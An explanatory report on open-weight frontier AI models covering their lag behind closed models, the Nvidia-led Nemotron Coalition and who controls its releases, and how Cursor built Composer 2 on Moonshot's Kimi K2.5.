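# Open-weight frontier AI: how companies build it together, how release is decided, and what it means for safety

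## What is an open-weight model, and how close are such models to the frontier?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does, so anyone who has them can run the model, study it, change it and pass it on. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through a service that the developer or a partner runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest language models closed, while most of the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of theirs.

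*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, lists private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and independence from the provider among the benefits of publishing a model's weights. It also notes that a developer who has published weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. How much that matters depends largely on how capable the published models are, and so on how far they are from the frontier, the level of the most capable models existing at a given date.

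### From the training run to a user's machine

Z.ai, a Beijing company, builds its GLM models in stages. The first and largest stage produces a base model. Z.ai trains a network on an enormous body of text, gradually adjusting its weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. A base model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, using worked examples and practice on tasks such as programming, with a reward for success. During post-training, the developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

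Post-training alone can add a good deal of capability. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. The two models share a base model, and "every gain comes from post-training", according to the company's announcement (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

An open-weight developer works much as a closed one does until release. Z.ai sells hosted access, in which users send text to the company's computers and receive text back without getting the weights. It also publishes the weights on Hugging Face, a hosting platform from which anyone can download them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights from there to test the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that its staff ran every test on the centre's own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. They used a compressed version that stores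 each weight in one byte instead of two, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. They checked their setup by reproducing the scores that Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

Someone who has the files can also train the model further, usually on a small set of data from one field. This is called fine-tuning, and it produces a derivative model. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the financial technology company Ramp and the accounting firm EY, for example, are fine-tuning Nvidia's open models for financial documents. Users of open-weight models don't need to own special hardware, because firms such as Together and Fireworks download the weights and sell hosted access to them.

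### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", but most of them are not. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires access to the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

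A typical release contains the weights, some code to run them and a technical report. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the data recipe. A release without the recipe fails the Initiative's AI definition. Mozilla prints ten criteria beside this finding, but they come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which doesn't require anything about training data. Mozilla also mentions a fuller release by a public consortium in Switzerland, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code together.

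A typical open-weight release lets a researcher run a model and examine its internals, but not inspect its training data or repeat the training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, acknowledges these limits and treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer shares and under what licence. Models that are equally easy to download can have different licences. The research institute Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in use. For most safety questions, however, the release of the weights is the deciding factor, because they are all a person needs to run or alter the model.

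### Who publishes, and what the models run on

Chinese companies lead the field in late 2026. Besides Z.ai, they include Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek (the V4 series), the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo) and Alibaba (Qwen). Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but offers others only as a service. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European publisher. In the United States, Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 while keeping its flagship models closed. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B but offered Muse Spark, in April 2026, only through its own service. Two newer American entrants are Reflection, a start-up, and Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December.

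On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count, and seven of the eight were Chinese. The count covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it leaves out requests that companies send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Few people can run the largest of these models at home. At one byte per weight, a billion weights (or parameters) take up a gigabyte of memory. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would take up 320 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the processors on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than two of them. The operator also needs memory for the text the model is processing. In practice, the natural choice is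 a server with eight of these processors, and a trillion-parameter model would nearly fill its memory.

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights at a time. This design makes a model faster and cheaper to run, but it saves little memory because all the weights must still be loaded.

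Smaller machines run weaker models. Mozilla compared the best model for each class of hardware using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below it. The delay for home users is still fairly short. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an August 2025 analysis found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

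### How far behind

To express the gap in months, an evaluator scores all the models on one scale and finds when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December with an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

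The lag depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, its lag was 64 days. The lag has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Lags measured at release therefore look shorter than averages over time.

Epoch AI's figure is such an average. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the leading open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate in months is imprecise because the underlying scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. Some of this uncertainty probably shifts all scores up or down together,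 which would not change the models' order, but a one-month difference between two estimates should not carry much weight.

Mozilla reached nearly the same estimate by a different method. It used data from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's fit puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. In that fit, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means their horizon is 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). The horizon of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months, and if both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection deserves caution, because Mozilla itself calls its analysis a simplified reproduction and is an advocate of open models.

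General indices can hide large differences in performance across kinds of work. Mozilla notes that Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a blind vote of developers on website code but clearly trailed the closed leader on professional knowledge work. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also found its offensive cyber capability significantly below that of the most recent frontier models.

UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap covers only cyber capability, and the range comes from two tests. The first consists of 70 separate problems in fields such as cryptography and website exploitation. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that are four months older. In the second test, a model must carry out a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude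 Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI gives the network test less weight because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long task. The networks also lack active defenders. The testers may have slightly underrated the open models, since they made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

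The same pattern appears with GLM-5.3. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own restricted Mythos model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But when the security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen long attack scenarios, it completed three, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags on cyber overall also differ. CAISI's parent agency puts the lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times, while Epoch AI puts it at six to seven, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Since the open model is the same, the disagreement must come from the choice of tasks or of closed models used for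 comparison.

The choice of benchmarks is probably the main reason estimates of the gap differ. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, in April 2026, placed it level with closed models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. It estimated ability much as examiners do with students, by modelling the chance that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability. On this scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of V4 Pro.

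CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that such gaps can be barely visible on one test and large on another. On an advanced high-school mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, both too close to the maximum to reveal much difference. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Overall, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older.

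Developers can tune a model towards public benchmarks, deliberately or not, more easily than towards tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on both kinds of test and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that evaluators often reach open models through outside hosting firms, and a poorly configured service can make a model look worse than it is. If that factor is even roughly right, the four-month gap on the general indices is closer to a lower bound than to a middle estimate.

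It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still cites estimates of 6 to 12 months, but these rest on work from 2024 and 2025. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap in that field had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap went from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which is no real change.

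Some observers now expect the gap to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts their developers' access to rented processors and closed developers make it harder to train a rival on their models' answers. The article bases this partly on an 18-point deficit on the Intelligence Index, where Mozilla had found a three-point deficit in September. But Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, so the two numbers do not measure the same thing, and Raschka's later figure of 93 days does not show the gap growing that sharply.

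All these lags are counted from the day a closed model became available, and developers may have had equally strong models in private for some time before that. The lags also don't measure what a model can be used for, and frontier models have become much more capable while the lag has stayed at a few months. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

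## How do several companies build one open frontier model together?

The Nemotron Coalition is a group of companies that contribute data, tests and expertise to Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia announced it with eight members on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference. Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president for generative AI, explained at the launch roughly that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, while many more would like to have an open one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The members' businesses differ widely, and Nvidia (2026) expected something different from each.

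| Member | Business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | French model developer | Joint development of the base model |
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Ability to handle images and video as well as text |
| Cursor | AI programming tool | Performance requirements from real use, and evaluation datasets |
| LangChain | Software for building AI agents | Reliable tool use, long tasks, and the "harness" that connects a model to its tools |
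| Perplexity | AI search and assistants | Experience of developing models for products with millions of users |
| Reflection AI | American developer of open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Indian developer of language models | Voice-first models for many languages and cultures |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Research start-up with a fine-tuning service | Collaboration on data |

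Some of these entries are much more definite than others. Cursor promised evaluation datasets, whereas "dependable open systems" describes Reflection's business more than a contribution. Nvidia wrote only that members "may contribute", so the list records expectations rather than obligations. The newsletter Turing Post drew up its own list of "most likely" roles and concluded that Nvidia and Mistral build the engine while the others improve it.

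### From base model to release

Mistral and Nvidia first develop the base model together on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's service for renting out its AI computers. According to Turing Post, Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, said at GTC that the training run usually takes less than a third of the computing power that goes into a model. Most of the rest goes to experiments and synthetic data, training material that other models generate.

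These proportions are probably the best argument for pooling. A company that trains alone has to find out for itself which data mixture works and which settings keep training stable. If the final run costs R and the experiments cost 2R, five companies working separately spend 15R. Together they might spend 3R, plus some coordination effort. Catanzaro made a similar point about Nvidia's research groups in January, in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. He said that as long as the groups worked independently, *k* projects needed *k* times the processors.

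The coalition surely saves less than this arithmetic implies. LangChain, for example, would probably not have trained a frontier base model on its own. Mistral, Reflection and others will keep building their own models, so they will still pay for many of their own experiments.

More members join at the post-training stage. Nvidia's work on Nemotron 3, the family before Nemotron 4, illustrates what they can contribute. Nvidia trained those models by reinforcement learning in many environments at once. Each environment has a task, a workspace where the model can act, and a program that scores the result. Software engineering had a separate stage because its tasks take much longer than ordinary reasoning problems. Another stage used human judgements of the model's answers. By Turing Post's count, Nvidia published 21 of these environments and 40 million post-training samples with Nemotron 3.

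Prime Intellect (2026), which joined the coalition in June, runs a public hub with more than 2,500 environments from over 400 contributors. It has offered them for Nemotron's post-training, along with software for running and scoring the tasks. Environment counts are not really comparable, since one environment may hold a handful of tasks and another thousands. Still, the hub's size suggests that a member without a large computing budget can contribute something Nvidia would take a long time to build.

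Finally, Nvidia is to share the base model openly and use it as the foundation of Nemotron 4. Other companies could then do all the post-training on the base model themselves, or fine-tune a finished Nemotron 4 model. Nvidia did not name a licence in March. It published training data and recipes as well as weights for Nemotron 3, but has not committed to doing so again.

### How a test set changes a model

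Cursor's evaluation datasets can have a large effect on what the model learns to do well, even though they may seem a small contribution next to a data centre full of processors. An invented example illustrates this.

Suppose Cursor supplies 500 tasks from real programming work. Each consists of a project's files, a request such as "let users log in with a phone number", and automatic tests that pass only if the change works. Nvidia has two trial versions of the model, trained on different mixtures of data. Version A solves 80% of a public set of short programming puzzles and 40% of Cursor's tasks. Version B solves 76% of the puzzles and 55% of Cursor's tasks. Engineers who had only the puzzle results would continue with A, but if they also had the results on Cursor's tasks, they would probably continue with B. All later training would build on that choice, so Cursor's tasks would influence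 the model even though it had not yet been trained on any of them.

The engineers can also learn from the failures. If version B often changes one file without updating the others that depend on it, the engineers can collect or generate practice problems that require changing several files together.

They can also turn tasks of this kind into reinforcement learning environments, where the tests determine the reward. In one common method, the model attempts each task several times, and attempt *i* earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then makes the steps of that attempt more or less likely in proportion to Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, where r̄ is the average reward over all attempts at the task. If two of eight attempts pass, r̄ is 0.25, so Aᵢ is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing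 from the task. The valuable tasks are therefore those the model can do only sometimes, and a company that sees every day where models fail its customers is well placed to find them.

Some of the tasks have to stay out of training, because a model's score on a task it has practised no longer indicates how it will handle new work. A more serious limit is that training improves only what the tests reward. If Cursor's tests check whether a log-in works but not whether it is secure, the model learns to write log-ins that work but may not be secure. The same holds for the model's own safety. None of the contributions that Nvidia listed in March was specifically a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Nvidia may run such tests itself, but the members' evaluations would then train the model to be useful and leave its safety entirely to Nvidia.

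### Nemotron 4 in December 2026

By early June the coalition had twelve members. The newcomers were Prime Intellect, H Company, Nous Research and NAVER Cloud, part of the Korean internet company NAVER. On 1 December Nvidia announced that eight more partners were joining, two in cybersecurity and six in software and data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*.

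Nvidia announced on the same day that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model of the new family, would come out in early 2027. A larger version, Ultra, and a smaller one, Lightning, are to follow. Nine months after the coalition's launch, nobody outside it can download Nemotron 4 weights yet.

Everything known about Nemotron 4 Super's performance comes from Nvidia and its partners. Nvidia claims that the model generates text five times faster than before, with "frontier accuracy" on agent tasks and the highest efficiency in its class. Speed and efficiency matter to a company that pays for millions of requests, but they don't show how close the model comes to the best closed models, and the efficiency claim depends on which models Nvidia counts as the same class. Three of the partners, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Salesforce, report accuracy gains of up to 60%, which is the best case rather than the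 usual one. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody will know how accurate the claims are until the model is released.

The independent evidence is about other models. Even Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, trailed the closed frontier by months, so Nvidia would have to improve considerably on its published models to reach that frontier.

In August, *The Information* reported, citing employees on the project, that the largest Nemotron 4 model would have at least a trillion parameters and that its final training was not complete. Nvidia did not confirm the details, according to *The Indian Express*. The employees thought the model could be ready by late autumn. The later date in Nvidia's announcement does not necessarily mean a delay, because the first release will be Super, not the largest version.

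Safety testing received more attention in December than in March. Nvidia worked with Microsoft and others to build Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for problems such as insecure code and harmful behaviour. Artificial Analysis has added part of it to its Safety Index, and Nvidia offers Model Risk Bench to enterprises for assessing models. A shared test could become a condition for release, but only if someone decides what score a model needs and what happens if it falls short.

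### Who decides on release

According to Turing Post, Catanzaro describes the coalition as a series of self-contained projects, each with its own partners, goals, licensing and contributions. If so, the coalition doesn't need one set of rules for every project. The terms between Nvidia and Mistral for the base model may well be in a private contract.

The companies have told the public little. Neither Nvidia's launch announcement nor the accounts by NAVER Cloud and Prime Intellect specify who owns the shared model, which safety tests it must pass, or whether members vote on its release. Turing Post saw no sign of democratic governance in the launch announcement and described the arrangement as centrally coordinated, with open output.

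Only the legal text at the end of the March announcement bears on who controls a release. In it, Nvidia reserves the development, release and timing of its products' features to its "sole discretion" and says that nothing in the announcement is a commitment. Large companies routinely include such text to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of how the members work together. Still, it means that the announcement gives no member a right to demand or stop publication.

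Nvidia's practical position also suggests that it controls release, because the training takes place on its cloud and the finished models carry its name. Suppose the finished model turned out to be unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and one of the new cybersecurity partners wanted to withhold it. The partner could argue, refuse further help or object in public, but without a contractual veto it could not stop Nvidia from publishing the weights. If Nvidia instead decided to withhold the model, members who had given data and tests on the understanding that everyone would get the result could publish it only if they had both a copy and the legal right to do so. Mistral, as co-developer, is the most likely to have both for the base model, but that is a guess.

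(The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and other companies formed in July 2026 to share safety and security tools, is a separate body.)

### What each party gains

In the Interconnects interview, Catanzaro called Nemotron a business decision, not charity, and gave two reasons for it. First, Nvidia has to decide years ahead which calculations its processors should do fastest, so it needs to know, for example, how few bits per number a model can tolerate in training. The large AI developers know a good deal about such questions but guard the answers, which were expensive to find, so Nvidia trains large models to find out for itself. Second, Nvidia expects to sell more processors as more people build with AI, and open models make it easier for them to do so.

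To learn how to design chips, Nvidia has to train frontier models, but it could keep them private. Of the two reasons, only the hope of a larger market gives it a reason to publish them. Nvidia's need to understand AI therefore makes the Nemotron project likely to last, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Nvidia's strongest models will always be open.

The commercial case for publishing models may have become stronger in 2026. Tom's Hardware links the December announcements to tighter export controls and falling rental prices for Nvidia's processors in parts of Asia. If cloud companies there buy fewer of them, Nvidia can make up some of the loss by persuading ordinary companies to run models on their own machines, and those companies need good models they can download. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester puts less weight on cost. He argues in ITPro's *Nvidia targets open source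 interoperability with new model coalitions, agentic frameworks* that companies want open models mainly because they can combine them with other systems, observe what they do and keep long-term control of them.

Cost gives application companies good reason to help train an open model for their own tasks. Perplexity uses a router, a program that sends each request to the model best suited to it. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said in December 2025 that the router could send work to fine-tuned open models such as Nemotron 3 Ultra and use proprietary models when a task needed them (Nvidia, 2025). If an open model costs a tenth as much per request as a closed one, sending it half of the requests cuts the total bill to 55% of what the closed model alone would cost, and sending it 70% cuts the bill to 37%. The company therefore saves more with each kind of task the open model learns to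 do reliably. It also gains a fallback in case a closed supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model.

NAVER Cloud's main concern is national independence in AI. It develops HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, and joined the coalition largely to improve it. According to NAVER Cloud (2026), the company suggests improvements to Nemotron's architecture and uses what it learns in the next version of HyperCLOVA X. But it trains that model from scratch on its own data, and it alone owns and controls the result. It contributes only source code to the open ecosystem. NAVER Cloud calls itself a co-developer, which may be fair for the engineering, but it has not shared its most valuable asset, the Korean model and the data behind it.

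Some members sell services based on the shared model. Prime Intellect publishes its contributions under permissive licences and offers a hosted service in which customers train Nemotron on their own work. A better and more popular model could bring it more customers. Turing Post suspects that Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab mainly gain prestige from being associated with Nvidia before they have proved themselves, while Nvidia benefits from their founders' reputations.

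### Free-riding and dependence on one sponsor

Once Nvidia publishes the weights, a company that contributed nothing can download them as easily as a member can. Cursor's competitors, for example, will be able to use a model that Cursor's tests helped improve. This is a free-rider problem, and it can leave everyone with a worse model than they would all have been willing to pay for.

Suppose a contribution costs one company *c* and is worth *b* to each of the *n* companies that use the model, including the contributor. The group gains if *nb* > *c*, but the contributor gains only if *b* > *c*. For example, if a test set costs $2 million to prepare and is worth $500,000 to each of ten companies, the group gains $3 million overall, but the company that prepares it loses $1.5 million. That company would do better to wait for another company to prepare it.

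Nvidia largely solves this problem for computing power, the most expensive part. It sells processors to nearly everyone who uses AI, so its own share of the benefit may well exceed the whole cost. Economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the common good even if it must pay the full cost alone. The Nemotron Coalition looks very much like such a group.

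The other members have weaker but real incentives. A company that supplies tests pulls the model towards its own customers' needs, and one that takes part in the research learns things before the release that outsiders learn later or never. Members can also contribute what they can easily share and keep what sets them apart, as NAVER Cloud does. The shared model will therefore probably receive plenty of tests, tools and general advice, but little of the private data that gives each company its advantage. This is not dishonest, but it limits how much of the companies' combined strength goes into the model, even when eight or twenty of them are listed as members.

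A group that relies on one large sponsor also risks losing its support if the sponsor changes its mind. In the Interconnects interview, the host, Nathan Lambert, recalled that Meta's Llama models had depended on Mark Zuckerberg's belief in open models, which then faded. Catanzaro said that Nvidia had once been more timid about openness and that its view had evolved during 2025. That view could change back. If it did, everyone could keep using the Nemotron models already published, but there would be no successors, and within a year or so the old ones would be far behind the frontier.

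The members could not easily replace Nvidia. Mistral, the strongest candidate to carry on alone, planned to install 18,000 Nvidia processors in the first phase of its own computing platform, according to Nvidia. Nvidia also designs each Nemotron model around the hardware it will run on, and trains the models in a compact number format that its newest processors handle especially fast. Other processors can run converted versions, but probably more slowly, and speed is the models' main selling point. ITPro has also reported that Nvidia is acquiring Hugging Face. Application companies that join to depend less on OpenAI or Anthropic therefore come to depend more on Nvidia. That may still be a good exchange, since Nvidia cannot switch off a model they have already downloaded.

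### Two projects without a corporate sponsor

Two earlier projects assigned the release decision differently. One was BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022. More than a thousand researchers joined, most of them as volunteers, and separate working groups handled areas such as data, model design, evaluation and law. They trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, using computing time granted by French state bodies. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages.

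The BLOOM project aimed from the start to produce an open model, so participants mainly had to decide the terms of release. They wrote a new licence that allowed anyone to download the model but prohibited a list of harmful uses, and released the weights under it in July 2022. As coordinator and host, Hugging Face had more influence than any single volunteer, but participants debated the release conditions publicly before the weights were finished. Nvidia has not reported a similar debate in its coalition. The weakness of BLOOM's licence was that it gave legal grounds for objecting to misuse but no technical means of preventing it.

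Apertus, the Swiss public model that Mozilla contrasts with ordinary open-weight releases, had far fewer decision-makers. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. They published it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, under a permissive licence without BLOOM's list of prohibited uses. The three institutions controlled the computers and the weights, so they decided whether to release the model. They answer to the Swiss public rather than shareholders.

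Public sponsorship meant that no chipmaker controlled the release decision, but both supercomputers still ran on Nvidia processors. Neither project produced a frontier model. Their much smaller budgets explain this well enough, so the two cases do not show that shared or public control makes models weak. The members of the Nemotron Coalition could use Nvidia's computing power and still agree, before training ends, on who must consent to a release and which tests the model must pass. Such an agreement would cost very little compared with training, but Nvidia would have to give up some of its discretion, and the other members have little leverage to press for one.

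## How do application companies and open developers depend on each other?

Most companies that build on open models don't belong to a coalition or have an agreement with the developer. They download the weights or rent access from a host, and the developer may never find out. Airbnb's customer service agent and the programming tool Cursor are two of the better-documented cases.

### From weights to product

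A company first has to decide where the model will run. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, according to ilSoftware (2026), while the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 744 gigabytes. Freely available programs such as vLLM and SGLang load the weights and process requests. A company can run these programs on its own servers, buy a packaged version such as NVIDIA's NIM, or rent the model from a cloud provider.

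Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to power its customer service agent, but told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American service providers, which keep its data separate (Hindustan Times carried the report). The choice of host determines who can see customers' messages, but it doesn't change the weights, so any bias or hidden weakness from Alibaba's training would remain on an American server. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, similarly said that risks remain even if companies use their own infrastructure.

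Airbnb also said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". That may be true of the company as a whole even if Qwen still handles most of the work in customer service. Airbnb gave no separate figure for customer service. It was responding to news that the US government might require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, so it had a reason to play down its reliance on them.

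After choosing a host, a company may post-train the model on its own data. It then tests the model on its own tasks, connects it to the product and keeps it running. Many projects stop before reaching production. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers named infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as obstacles more often than weak model performance (17%). A supplier of a closed model does much of this work for its customers and includes it in the price.

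### How Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2

Cursor built Composer 2, its March 2026 programming model, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in two long stages. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training in detail.

The engineers chose the base model partly on how well it could run in production and partly on internal tests, including its perplexity on Cursor's own code. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. If the model gives the actual next piece a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

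Cursor then continued training the base model on a large body of text, most of it code. To check that this would help with later reinforcement learning, it gave three versions of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of the same training, then put each through identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had learned to predict code better also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. For the second stage of Composer 2's training, Cursor used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in close copies of the environment that its customers use.

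Cursor also relied on a host, Fireworks AI, during training. Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted the tasks, while Cursor updated the weights on its own machines and sent Fireworks only the changes, a few gigabytes at a time. Fireworks quotes Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, as saying Cursor would rather have its engineers improve training than build a system for running models.

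Composer 2's gains over Kimi K2.5 varied considerably by test. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' programming sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and GPT-5.4 (63.9). On Terminal-Bench, a public test, Composer 2 scored 10.9 points higher than Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 and 14.4 higher than Cursor's. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Cursor measured Kimi K2.5 at 65.1 on that test, but Moonshot measured it at 73.0, so the improvement may be close to zero. CursorBench favours a model trained in Cursor's environment, but customers also use the model in that environment.

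Cursor did not name Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Within hours, an outside developer identified the base model by passing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and reading the model's identifier, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss". Cursor has since been open about the base model. Rush names Kimi K2.5 and thanks the team behind it in *A technical report on Composer 2*, and Cursor states that Composer 2.5 uses the same base.

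Cursor has also stressed how much of the work was its own. Cursor employee Lee Robinson attributed roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining to the base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the computing power went into its additional training. If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor used almost six times as much computing power as Moonshot did on the base model. Such figures probably understate how much Cursor relied on Moonshot, because they seem to leave out the experiments Moonshot needed to run before it could train a good base model.

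Cursor may not need an outside base model for much longer, because it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of its new owner, SpaceX. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### What flows back to the developer

Moonshot got some useful knowledge in return. It can read how Cursor trained Composer 2 and see that Kimi K2.5 did poorly on CursorBench. Cursor also published some of its low-level code for training on Nvidia processors. Moonshot's competitors can use all of this too.

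Cursor kept the most valuable parts of its work to itself. It offered Composer 2 only inside its own product, as far as VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* could establish. It has not disclosed the additional training data for Composer 2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, is internal, so Moonshot knows its model's score but not which tasks the model failed. In the Nemotron Coalition, however, NVIDIA expects Cursor to supply evaluation datasets.

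Application companies have a reason to report bugs to the developer, because if the next version includes a fix, they no longer have to maintain their own. But information about what users ask for, where the model fails and how some users misuse it usually stays with the application company or its host. An open developer therefore learns less from a widely used model, including about misuse, than a closed developer would from its own service.

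Open developers can earn money through paid hosting, because customers will pay them for a model they could download for free. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, about a month after it released Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers offered commitments of tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity. The revenue figure comes from unnamed sources, and it doesn't show how much of the demand was due to publishing the weights.

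Moonshot may also have earned money from Composer 2. It described Cursor's use of Kimi through Fireworks as an authorised commercial partnership, but the companies have not published the terms.

### When a supplier can withdraw its model

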